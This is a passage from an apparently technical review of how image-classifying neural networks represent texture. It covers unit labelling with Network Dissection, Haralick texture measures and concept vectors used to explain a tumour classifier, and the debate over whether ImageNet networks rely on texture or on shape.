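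In AlexNet, colour and texture labels dominate in Conv1 and Conv2, and more object and part detectors appear in Conv5. Conv5 can still contain texture detectors, however. MIT CSAIL's *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, which lists units in the Conv5 layer of a network trained on scenes, includes at least three "grid" units, with scores of 0.09, 0.08 and 0.05.

The labels are least reliable in the early layers, where texture is most common. Bau and colleagues showed people the 15 image patches that most strongly activated each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes, and asked whether a description fitted most of them. They first found the units for which people accepted a human-written description. For those units, they then tested the automatic label and had a second group judge the human-written description.

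| | Conv1 | Conv2 | Conv3 | Conv4 | Conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with an accepted written description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Written description accepted by the second group | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Automatic label accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

In Conv1, people accepted the automatic label for only about 21 of the 57 units. Broden has no labels for edge orientation, so an edge filter can only get a label from another category, such as "banded". So some of the texture units the method finds in the first layers may be ordinary edge filters.

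### Rotating a layer's axes

If random mixtures of units could be labelled as easily as single units, the labels would reveal little about how the network divides up its work. To test whether they could, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 responses of Conv5 at each position, which turned them into 256 mixtures.

If one unit responds to grids with strength a and another to grass with strength b, rotating their activations by 45° gives the mixtures 0.71(a − b) and 0.71(a + b). The second responds to both grids and grass, and neither has one clear meaning. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could begin by reversing it, and the network would then classify images exactly as before.

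After the rotation, the layer matched 80% fewer different labels, so single units match nameable things far more often than random mixtures of units do. The remaining fifth is a baseline for how many different labels random mixtures of trained units match.

The number of texture detectors in the last convolutional layer depends partly on the training task and settings, not only on depth. Networks trained without human labels, for example to add colour to grey photographs, had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A version trained without dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, also had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Detectors for objects and parts emerged in Conv5 after about 10,000 of 300,000 training steps, and Bau and colleagues found no sign that these units detected textures first.

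### Sanity checks for labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 measures of how well a label describes a unit. Each test starts with a good label and makes it worse. The missing labels test randomly removes the label from half of the images that have it, as if the description were too narrow. The extra labels test adds the label to random images until twice as many have it, as if the description were too broad. A useful measure should give both altered versions a lower score than the original.

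Consider 1,000 images, of which 20 are striped, and a unit that is active for exactly those 20. Here is how four measures respond:

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 striped images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only 10 of them | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| All 20 and 20 others | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 |

Recall is the share of active images that have the label, and precision is the share of labelled images that activate the unit. Accuracy, the share of images on which label and unit agree, hardly changes between labels because most images are neither striped nor active. Precision can stay high when a label is too narrow, and recall can stay high when it is too broad, but IoU drops in both cases.

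In sanity checks on real units from vision and language models, IoU fell for 93.6% of units when labels were missing and for 99.8% when there were extra labels, so it passed. Recall failed the extra labels test because it fell for none of the units. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that asking people whether a description fits a unit's strongest images amounts to measuring recall. Bau and colleagues checked their labels in nearly this way, so their IoU score passes the sanity checks but their human evaluation would not. For example, the label "pattern" could fit all 15 patches for a unit that responds only to grids.

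Passing the tests is a minimum requirement. The score has to fall by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the tests do not show that 0.04 is a sensible threshold. In a separate experiment on units whose meaning was known, such as the output units for each class, correlation was the best measure at ranking right labels above wrong ones. Its average score was 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for recall. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that IoU does worse because it reduces each response to active or inactive. *Network Dissection* also uses the same images to choose a unit's best label and to report that label's score. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend separate images for the two steps, since the best of many labels tends to look better than it is.

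### Agreement with human texture categories

The previous section described how De Paolis and colleagues clustered Gram matrices. They analysed whole layers instead of single units, using five layers from each of 12 networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception-v3, three DenseNets and five ResNets. The clusters generally matched the 47 human categories better in deeper layers, and in most networks the match was best in the last of the five. In AlexNet it improved quickly over the early layers and then levelled off.

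The five layers were meant to lie at similar relative depths in every network, but in the published list they do not always. For Inception-v3, all five come from the first few convolutions, before the main body of the network. For the ResNets, the first two listed layers are the same. The trend within VGG or AlexNet is therefore more reliable than a comparison between families.

De Paolis and colleagues then asked whether networks that predict brain data better also group textures more like people do. They compared the result for each network's best layer with the network's results on Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks for how well a network predicts the responses of neurons and human behaviour in object recognition.

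| Brain-Score measure | Correlation with texture agreement | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.13 | 0.68 |
| All neural benchmarks | −0.17 | 0.60 |
| Behaviour | −0.03 | 0.92 |
| V1 | −0.23 | 0.47 |
| V2 | −0.26 | 0.41 |
| V4 | −0.06 | 0.84 |
| IT (inferotemporal cortex) | −0.10 | 0.74 |

All the correlations are slightly negative, and none is significant. The sample has only twelve networks, and two of them may have too much influence. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 have V4 scores of 0.06 and 0.01, while the other ten score between 0.36 and 0.40.

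De Paolis and colleagues conclude that texture perception relies on mechanisms that networks trained on object recognition do not capture well, though their simple distance measure may also explain this result. They did not test an untrained network. Since Gram matrices of random filters can also distinguish textures, some of the best layer's 2.7 bits may not depend on training.

### Where the three measures agree

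On both the noise test and the human categories, AlexNet's first layer does worst, the main improvement comes early, and later layers change less. The first layer does worst partly because a Gram matrix of its linear responses contains only products of pairs of pixels, and randomising an image's phases leaves the averages of these products unchanged. The matrix therefore can't distinguish a texture from its matched noise. For the same reason, a linear filter's average squared response is the same for both.

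*Network Dissection* seems to contradict this, since it finds mostly texture and colour in the first two layers. But the texture label "banded" largely describes orientation and spatial frequency, which the noise preserves, so a filter for horizontal stripes can be correctly labelled "banded" and still have a modulation index near 0. The dominance of texture labels in early layers also reflects the lack of units that match objects as much as the number that match textures.

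The values of the three measures cannot be compared, because an index of 0.18 is an average over units for grey synthetic images, an IoU of 0.09 belongs to one unit and one label, and 2.7 bits describes a whole layer. *Network Dissection* and the study by de Paolis and colleagues share 47 texture categories but use them differently, as the rotation experiment shows. Applying the same rotation to all of a layer's responses does not change the distance between any two complete Gram matrices. De Paolis and colleagues count each pair of units once instead of twice, so their distances could change, but by a factor of at most 1.4. A rotation that removes 80% of the distinct labels in Conv5 might therefore barely affect how well the layer's Gram matrices match human categories.

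## Texture measures used to explain a tumour classifier

The texture labels in *Network Dissection* describe everyday patterns such as bands and grids, which do little to help a doctor understand why a network has marked tissue as cancerous. Pathologists judge tissue partly by its cell nuclei. The Nottingham system for grading breast cancer, for example, considers how much the nuclei vary in size, shape and texture. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) turns these criteria into numbers and uses them to explain a network that detects tumour tissue in lymph nodes.

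They chose six measures. Three describe the shape of the nuclei: area, eccentricity (how elongated they are) and Euler number (which depends on the number of holes). The other three are texture measures that Robert Haralick and colleagues introduced in 1973: contrast, correlation and angular second moment (ASM).

### Co-occurrence matrices and Haralick measures

Haralick's measures start from a grey-level co-occurrence matrix, which counts how often each pair of brightness levels occurs at a fixed offset, such as one pixel to the right. Here are two patches with four brightness levels:

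```
Patch P          Patch Q
0 0 1 1          0 3 0 3
0 0 1 1          3 0 3 0
2 2 3 3          1 2 1 2
2 2 3 3          2 1 2 1
```

Both patches have four pixels of each level, so their brightness histograms are identical. Each has 12 pairs of horizontal neighbours. Counting every pair in both directions gives 24 entries:

```
Matrix of P           Matrix of Q
    0  1  2  3            0  1  2  3
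0   4  2  0  0        0   0  0  0  6
1   2  4  0  0        1   0  0  6  0
2   0  0  4  2        2   0  6  0  0
3   0  0  2  4        3   6  0  0  0
```

Dividing each entry by 24 gives the share p<sub>ij</sub> of pairs with levels i and j. With μ for the average level and σ² for its variance, the measures are

$$\text{contrast}=\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2p_{ij},\qquad \text{correlation}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-\mu)(j-\mu)\,p_{ij}}{\sigma^2},\qquad \text{ASM}=\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}^2.$$

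For patch P, eight of the 24 pairs lie next to the diagonal, differing by one level, and the rest lie on it, so the contrast is 8/24, or 0.33. For patch Q, 12 pairs differ by three levels and 12 by one, so the contrast is (12×9 + 12×1)/24 = 5. Both patches have an average level of 1.5 and a variance of 1.25, which gives correlations of 0.87 for P and −1 for Q. ASM is high when a few combinations of levels dominate. It is 0.14 for P, 0.25 for Q and 1 for a completely uniform patch.

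The result depends on the offset. With vertical neighbours, the contrast of P rises to 1.33, so programs often compute matrices for several directions.

Contrast and correlation are also linked. Expanding the square in the formula for contrast shows that

$$\text{correlation}=1-\frac{\text{contrast}}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Among patches with the same variance in brightness, the two measures therefore carry the same information with opposite signs.

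### From a measure to a direction

The classifier is ResNet101, a 101-layer convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. Graziani and colleagues trained it further on more than 40,000 patches from Camelyon16 and Camelyon17, two collections of lymph-node slides with marked tumour regions. For each 224×224-pixel patch, the network outputs a tumour score f between 0 and 1. It classified 92.4% of validation patches correctly, compared with 98.7% for the patch classifier used in a leading entry in the Camelyon17 competition. Its error rate was nearly six times as high, although Graziani and colleagues describe its performance as just below the competitor's.

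Measuring nuclei requires their outlines, which they took from another dataset with hand-drawn boundaries. From its breast slides they cut 300 patches and averaged each measure over the nuclei in a patch. They then ran the patches through the network, recorded the responses Φ of one layer, and fitted a linear regression that predicts the measure c from the responses:

$$c(x)\approx v\cdot\Phi(x).$$

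The list of weights v is the regression concept vector. It points in the direction in which the measure increases fastest among the layer's responses. The sensitivity of the tumour score to the measure is the rate at which f changes in this direction:

$$S(x)=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \Phi(x)}\cdot v.$$

For example, suppose a layer has only two responses, a and b, and the regression predicts contrast as 3a − 4b. Scaled to length one, v is (0.6, −0.8). If the tumour score of a patch rises by 0.2 per unit of a and falls by 0.1 per unit of b, the sensitivity is 0.6×0.2 + 0.8×0.1 = 0.20, so moving towards higher contrast raises the score.

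The method extends Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues proposed for concepts that an image either has or lacks, such as stripes. The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive sensitivity. Graziani and colleagues added a bidirectional relevance score,

$$Br=R^2\times\frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma},$$

where μ̂ and σ̂ are the average and standard deviation of the sensitivities over a set of patches, and R² is the share of the measure's variance that the regression explains. With an R² of 0.5, sensitivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give 0.5 × 0.2/0.1 = 1, while −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 give 0.5 × 0.1/0.3 = 0.17. Finally, they divide the scores of all measures by the largest absolute value, so that the top measure always gets 1 or −1.

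Br was meant to reflect the size of the sensitivities, which TCAV leaves out. But dividing every sensitivity by 1,000 leaves μ̂/σ̂ unchanged, so Br measures how consistent the effect is across patches, not how large it is. A score of −1 means that a measure has the largest absolute Br of those tested, but its effect on the tumour score could still be tiny.

### Nuclear texture in the tumour network

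Graziani and colleagues computed sensitivities on 300 Camelyon17 patches. Contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, so higher contrast tended to raise the tumour score. Correlation had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so smoother nuclei pushed the network towards "no tumour". Eccentricity and Euler number had Br scores near zero, and their regressions were unreliable.

The same group repeated the analysis in *Concept attribution*, where Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) give the results for the four measures that the regressions could predict:

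| Measure | R², first layer | R², deepest layer tested | TCAV | Br |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Contrast | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| ASM | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Correlation | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.01 | −1 |

The two scores conflict for nuclear area. The average sensitivity to area is positive, but moving towards larger nuclei raised the tumour score in only 34% of patches, even though pathologists assign higher grades to larger nuclei.

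The 2018 analysis relates the texture result to hyperchromatism, the unusually dark staining of nuclei that the Nottingham system treats as a sign of abnormality. The two correspond only loosely, because Haralick's contrast measures differences between neighbouring pixels and is therefore 0 for a uniformly dark nucleus.

Graziani and colleagues computed the scores 30 times to check that they were not due to chance. They then used t-tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, to see whether the results differed from the averages expected for random directions, which are 0.5 for TCAV and 0 for Br. All p-values were 0.002 or lower for contrast, correlation, ASM and area. The p-values for eccentricity were 0.02 with TCAV and 0.30 with Br, and those for Euler number were 0.01 with TCAV and 1.0 with Br. Br is therefore better for ruling out the two measures that the network doesn't seem to represent.

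The repeats draw on the same 300 nuclei patches, so they show that the calculation is stable but not that the result would hold for other patients. A TCAV score far from 0.5 may also mean little in the layers near the output. In the last layer before the output, f is an S-shaped function s of a weighted sum w·Φ, so the sensitivity is

$$S(x)=s'(w\cdot\Phi(x))\,(w\cdot v).$$

Because s′ is always positive, the directional derivative has the same sign for every patch, and the TCAV score is 0 or 1 for any direction with an effect. Almost any fixed direction would therefore appear significant in a test against 0.5, the average score of random directions. Comparing the score with the individual scores of many random directions would avoid this.

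### How well the regressions predict the measures

A regression with 300 patches and hundreds of thousands of responses can match almost any list of 300 values exactly, so R² is meaningful only on patches that were not used for fitting, which is how *Concept attribution* defines it. In a test on a network for handwritten digits, Graziani and colleagues replaced the measures with random values, and R² fell to zero or below. This rules out a regression that fits noise, as label shuffling in *IRIS* does for orientation tuning.

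They also reduced each unit's output map to either its largest or its average response. In the deepest layer, keeping the largest response raised the R² for contrast from 0.43 to 0.63 and that for ASM from 0.50 to 0.70. In the first layer, the R² for all four measures was 0 with the average response but between 0.24 and 0.49 with the largest. How well a layer seems to represent a measure therefore depends on how the researcher sets up the regression. Adjusting for the 64 predictors in the first layer reduced the R² for contrast from 0.24 to 0.04.

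### Decodable and used

A measure is decodable from a layer if someone can predict it from the layer's responses, and the network uses it if changing it inside the network changes the output. R² measures only decodability, as *Concept attribution* acknowledges, while the sensitivity is meant to measure use. For example, if a layer contains one response for contrast and another for darkness, and the output depends only on darkness, contrast is perfectly decodable but has a sensitivity of zero.

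This protection fails if the layer represents something correlated with the measure rather than the measure itself. Suppose a layer records only how dark the nuclei are, and darkness and contrast have a correlation of 0.7 across patches. Regressing contrast on this layer gives the direction of darkness, with an R² of 0.49. If dark nuclei raise the tumour score, contrast gets a positive sensitivity even though the layer doesn't represent it. A correlated feature like this would produce an R² in the range of 0.43 to 0.50 seen in the last column of R² values above.

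In the group's digit experiment, a network that tells zeros from ones has vectors for eccentricity and perimeter that point in almost exactly opposite directions, 174° apart. Each has an R² of 0.91, and their Br scores are 0.92 and −0.92. The network could be using either property, or a third one that changes with both, and the scores are not enough to determine which. The same applies to contrast and correlation in the tumour network. Their scores have opposite signs, as expected from the formula linking them, so they may be one finding counted twice.

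Fitting several related measures together does not solve the problem either. In *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026) used image measures to predict how much accuracy a heart-segmentation network loses on images from another source. Two of their distance measures had a correlation of 0.996 with each other, and both rose with the drop in accuracy, but a regression gave them coefficients of +0.185 and −0.156. Elyasi and colleagues attribute the opposite signs to instability, not to opposite effects.

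Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) examine these weaknesses in *Explaining Explainability*. They call a concept vector entangled if it also separates images with and without a second concept, and they recommend checking the similarity between the vectors of related concepts. They name a 2020 paper by Graziani and colleagues as one that would have benefited from this check. In Nicolson and colleagues' example of a melanoma classifier, entangled concepts made the explanations uninterpretable. The choice of images without the concept also substantially changed a vector's meaning.

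They also show that vectors from different layers may affect the output differently, so they recommend testing several layers. A vector can encode where a pattern appears too, such as stripes on the right-hand side. This can happen when a regression gives each position its own weight, as in the 2018 analysis. Reducing each output map to one number removes most of this risk.

*Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025), a study of chest X-rays, compares its concept vectors with random vectors and checks whether they stay similar across batches and datasets. These checks would expose a direction that arose by chance, but they would not tell apart two measures that always occur together.

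Neither tumour analysis includes an untrained network, but a regression could probably predict contrast fairly well from one. Contrast is the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels, so squaring and averaging the responses of a filter with weights −1 and 1 gives the contrast. For patch Q, the squared responses add up to 60 over 12 pairs, which again gives 5. A varied set of random filters captures much of the same information, which is also why random filters can produce good textures. Measuring contrast only inside nuclei makes it harder to predict.

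Results from the group's other medical application support the same conclusion. The group measured the curvature, width and twisting of blood vessels in the retinas of premature babies. Average responses from a network's first layer predicted these measures with an R² of 0.56 to 0.72, compared with 0.54 to 0.80 for deeper layers.

The tumour network also needs to be compared with its ImageNet starting point, because *Concept attribution* describes the Camelyon patches as training data for the network's decision layer. If the earlier layers kept their ImageNet weights, the R² values describe features learned from ordinary photographs, and tumour training changed only how the last layer combines them.

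A more direct test of whether the network uses texture would be to change the images, for example by smoothing the texture inside the nuclei while keeping their colour and outline, and measure how the tumour score changes. Researchers have run related experiments on medical classifiers by suppressing texture or colour in the whole image. Without such a test, the tumour analysis supports the claim that the score varies with something related to nuclear texture, but not that the network relies on Haralick's measures. This kind of analysis has nevertheless spread, and *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) describes its use on breast X-rays.

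### Texture measures against network features

Another way to judge hand-designed measures is to use them for diagnosis. *A Comparative Study of CNN, BoVW and LBP*, an early comparison by Kumar, Babaie and colleagues (2017), used 960 tissue images in 20 classes. Its texture measure was the local binary pattern (LBP), which records, for each pixel, which neighbours are brighter and makes a histogram of the results.

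In *A Comparative Analysis of Image Descriptors for Histopathological Classification of Gastric Cancer*, Usai, Loddo and colleagues (2025) classified 33,284 images of stomach tissue as healthy or cancerous. They computed Haralick measures in four directions and compared them with features from networks trained only on ImageNet.

In *Radiomics–Foundation Fusion for Interpretable RCC Classification*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguished the most common type of kidney cancer from other types on CT scans. They used 73 radiomics features, which are predefined measures of shape, brightness and texture, and learned features from MedVAE, a network pretrained on medical images. They report the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one (50% is chance).

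| Study | Hand-designed measures | Network features |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, 20 tissue classes (accuracy) | 90.6% (LBP) | 94.7% |
| Usai and colleagues, stomach cancer (accuracy) | 76.8% (Haralick), 79.6% (LBP) | 91.9% |
| Liang and colleagues, kidney cancer type (AUC) | 74.4% (radiomics) | 63.2% |

In the stomach study, always answering "healthy" would be right 60.6% of the time. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, achieved about half as much improvement over that baseline with 13 Haralick measures as was achieved with 1,920 network features. A support vector machine reached only 62.1% with the same 13 measures, so the result also depends on the classifier.

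The small tissue dataset favours texture measures because the 48 images in each class come from a single slide, so a program can succeed by recognising the slide. Kumar and colleagues got their best result, 96.5%, with a dictionary of LBP patches, though they tested it with different splits of the data.

The kidney study had only about 60 test patients, judging from its reported rates. The 95% confidence intervals, 61.2% to 87.3% for radiomics and 46.0% to 79.9% for MedVAE, overlap, so it is uncertain which is better. Combining the two gave the highest AUC, 82.7%. To see which radiomics measures the combined model used, Liang and colleagues shuffled one measure at a time among the patients and recorded the drop in AUC. Shuffling texture measures caused the largest drops. Unlike a concept vector's sensitivity, this test changes the model's input and measures its performance, but it can undervalue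 a measure if a similar one is left unshuffled.

They also inspected the weights with which the model mixes the two sources, and concluded that radiomics dominates because the image features received an average weight of only 0.12. But passing only the radiomics measures through the trained model gave an AUC of 52.9%, close to chance, while the image features alone gave 60.4%. A source with a small weight can still contribute a lot if its values are large, so the weights don't show which source the model depends on.

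Neukirch, Maurer and Strodthoff (2026) ran a larger benchmark on lung cancer in *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography*. They trained classifiers on scans of 338 patients and scored each by the lower of its AUCs on two test groups, one from a separate collection. Of their 105 radiomics measures, 73 describe texture. Radiomics gave the best AUC for tumour stage, 0.72. But stage depends largely on tumour size, which the shape measures record directly, so this result is weak evidence about texture.

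Features from Curia, a network pretrained on medical scans, were best at distinguishing squamous cell cancer from other types, with an AUC of 0.63. On average, the gap between the best and worst classifier was 0.11 for both tasks, slightly more than the 0.09 between the best and worst features.

Elyasi and colleagues used hand-designed and learned features to measure the distance between heart-ultrasound datasets. For 15 pairs of datasets, they correlated this distance with the accuracy of segmentation networks trained on one dataset and applied to the other. The correlation was −0.85 for hand-designed measures of the whole image, −0.83 for features from a network trained to reconstruct images, and −0.94 for features from the segmentation networks. One unusual dataset, CAMUS, accounts for much of these correlations. The hand-designed measures were nearly as informative as the learned ones,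 and they let the researchers identify which image properties differed between datasets.

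## Whether ImageNet classifiers rely on texture or shape

The best-known summary of what image classifiers learn comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The claim describes the decisions of a whole network rather than the tuning of a unit or the contents of a layer. Researchers have since disputed both the experiment and the meaning of "texture".

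### Images with the shape of one class and the texture of another

Before this work, some findings did not fit the common view that networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. BagNets, which are ResNets altered so that each unit receives input from only a small patch of the image, still classify ImageNet photographs well. With 9×9-pixel patches, a BagNet had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

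To test the two views against each other, Geirhos and colleagues made cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture belong to different classes. They used style transfer, which matches the Gram matrices of a texture photograph while preserving the content of an object photograph. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 classified it as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 64%, and no kind of cat was among its top three predictions.

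They started from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, in 16 everyday categories. A bottle has no distinctive surface, so its "texture" was a picture of many bottles side by side. They kept only photographs that all four networks in the test classified correctly. From these they generated 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, then excluded the 80 whose shape and texture categories matched.

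The score, called shape bias, ignores every answer that matches neither category:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked one of 16 icons.

| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
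| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

On images whose texture and shape indicated different classes, InceptionV1 classified by texture more than twice as often as by shape, although it contains the curve detectors described earlier. A network can therefore have units that respond to shape and still classify such images mostly by texture.

Two control experiments are relevant to later criticism. In one, people told to ignore shape and click on the texture still gave many shape answers. In the other, Geirhos and colleagues filled an object's silhouette with a texture photograph and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was weaker with these images.

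### Changing the bias by training

Geirhos and colleagues also made Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet photograph is repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that local texture no longer predicts the class. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on ImageNet. The bias therefore depends on the training images and is not fixed by the architecture.

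They argue that a shape bias also makes networks more robust, but their results on a benchmark of 15 image corruptions, such as noise and fog, are mixed. The ordinary network had a corruption error of 76.7 (lower is better). Training on both stylised and ordinary images reduced it to 69.3, but the network trained only on stylised images, which had the 81% shape bias, had an error of 77.3.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, summarise *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) as showing that training objectives and augmentations (random alterations of training images, such as blurring) affect texture bias more than architecture does.

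A network with a higher shape bias does not necessarily use the overall layout of an object. *The Shape of Events* (2026) cut images into patches and shuffled or rotated the patches, which destroys shapes that extend across them. The accuracy of a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet fell in much the same way as an ordinary network's. Training on stylised images had changed which cue the network followed when shape and texture conflicted, but had not made it more sensitive to large-scale shape.

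### Three objections to the cue-conflict images

Burgert and colleagues make three objections. First, style transfer carries over colour and pieces of contour along with texture, so a "texture" answer may be a response to local shape. Second, it puts the texture everywhere, including the background, while the shape appears only once. This favours the texture class because convolutional networks add up evidence across positions. Third, the icons that people clicked were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

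The silhouette control supports the second objection, since confining the texture to the object reduced the networks' texture bias. Geirhos and colleagues find those images hard to interpret because they don't separate shape and texture clearly. The third objection is plausible, but nobody in this exchange repeated the cue-conflict experiment with written class names, so the size of the effect is unknown.

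Burgert and colleagues also argue that a conflict between cues shows which one dominates, but that a network might rely on the other for ordinary photographs. To measure reliance, they weaken one property of an image at a time and record how much accuracy remains.

### Suppressing one property at a time

To suppress shape, the group cuts an image into a grid of patches and shuffles them. A 3×3 grid, with patches about 75 pixels wide, is meant to remove global shape, and a 6×6 grid, with patches about 37 pixels wide, is meant to remove local shape as well. Rotating each patch in place is an alternative.

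They suppress texture with a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those that are close and similar in colour. This smooths out slight variations within a surface but preserves strong edges, because pixels on the far side of an edge differ in colour and get little weight. Gaussian blur, the alternative, also smooths across edges. Converting the image to grey removes colour.

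They check these manipulations with four fixed measures, each of which compares the altered image with the original:

- **Local variance** divides the image into 11×11-pixel windows, computes the variance of brightness in each and averages the results.
- **High-frequency energy** is the share of the image's energy in its fine detail.
- **Edge similarity** compares maps of gradient size for the two images.
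- **Gradient correlation** is the correlation between the gradients of the two images at the same pixels, averaged over the horizontal and vertical directions.

The first two are meant to measure texture and the last two shape. If x is the original and x̂ the altered image, the score for local variance is

$$LV=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\text{average window variance of }\hat x}{\text{average window variance of }x}\right),$$

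and high-frequency energy has the same form. The table gives average scores for 800 ImageNet photographs, where 1 means unchanged.

| Manipulation | Local variance | High-frequency energy | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.548 | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.855 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.392 | 0.306 | 0.744 | 0.579 |
| Shuffled patches (6×6) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.205 | 0.147 |
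| Rotated patches (6×6) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.339 | 0.247 |

The bilateral filter roughly halves the texture measures and keeps most of the shape measures, while shuffling does the reverse. Shuffling may still change texture despite its scores of exactly 1.000, because it creates new edges where patches meet. These edges would raise both texture measures, and the formula scores any increase as 1.

Local variance also measures more than texture. If a window contains only an object's border, so that each row reads 0, 0, 100, 100, its variance is 2,500. Averaging each pixel with its left and right neighbours (and repeating the outer values) gives 0, 33, 67, 100, with a variance of about 1,389. The score falls to 0.56, although the window contained no texture.

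### Results for people and networks

The images came from the same 16 categories, with 50 per category. Each of the 20 participants saw every image in only one version. They chose from written class names in alphabetical order, so silhouettes could not influence them, and they could also answer "not clear". The table shows relative accuracy, defined as accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on the originals.

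| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |

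Suppressing local shape reduced performance by far the most, for people as well as networks. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no built-in texture bias and that older ones rely mainly on local shape. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the rise from 28% to 62% must come from training. EfficientNet kept only 24% despite a modern training method, so such training does not always help.

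The exact figures depend partly on scoring. The group added up the probabilities of all ImageNet classes within a category and counted an answer as correct only if the total exceeded 0.5. When they instead took the most probable category, the standard ResNet-50 scored 36% rather than 28% under local shape suppression and 84% rather than 80% under texture suppression. The order of the results did not change.

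### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

The suppression method doesn't require images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, so it also works on images for which such a combination makes little sense. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five datasets of photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite images. To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that chance is 0 and accuracy on the original images is 1. If chance is 20% and a network's accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, its rescaled accuracy is (40 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 0.5.

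For photographs, shuffling patches reduced performance the most, and removing texture or colour had little effect. Medical classifiers depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which are greyscale. Smoothing out texture hurt satellite classifiers the most, and removing colour also hurt them. This makes sense for classes such as fields and residential areas, which have a characteristic surface rather than an outline.

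The medical average combines very different results. Smoothing reduced accuracy moderately for tissue and blood-cell images but had little effect for retina and skin images. The retina classifier was right only about 58% of the time on unaltered images, so its results are weak evidence of which features a good classifier would use. Satellite classifiers that started from ImageNet weights were up to 20% less affected by the removal of texture or colour and up to 7% more affected by shuffling, so part of the difference between domains depends on how the networks were trained.

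### Weaknesses of the suppression test

Most of the 800 test images were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and a few were added by hand to categories that had too few. Such images are probably easy and typical, which could make networks look more robust than they are. On ImageNet's full set of 1,000 classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy under texture suppression and 24% under local shape suppression. The drop from 80% to 62% cannot be attributed to image selection alone, because finer classes also make the task harder. Still, 88% of classes lost more accuracy when local shape was suppressed than when texture was. Exceptions that relied unusually little on local shape include corn, zebras, stone walls and spiders' webs.

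The false edges are a more serious problem. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the two-pixel-wide seams from a shuffled image over the original, leaving every patch in its place. The table gives the share of accuracy that remained.

| Network | Seams only, 4×4 | Shuffled, 4×4 | Seams only, 8×8 | Shuffled, 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 81% | 55% | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 84% | 55% | 34% |
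| ConvNeXt V2 | 96% | 86% | 91% | 35% |

Since shuffling does more damage than the seams, the group concludes that false edges alone do not explain the results. But they may explain a large part. In the 8×8 grid, the seams cover only about 12% of the pixels but account for 46 of the 93 points that the standard ResNet-50 loses to shuffling. For the modern ResNet-50 and the 4×4 grid, they account for 13 of 16 points. Drawing lines over a photograph also interrupts some real contours, so these losses reflect both false edges and broken contours. The main experiment used a 6×6 grid, which has no such control.

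The manipulations also differ in strength. By the group's measures, the bilateral filter leaves about half of the texture, while shuffling a 6×6 grid leaves less than a fifth of the shape. A network that relied equally on texture and shape would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffling than from the filter.

### How one network can receive both verdicts

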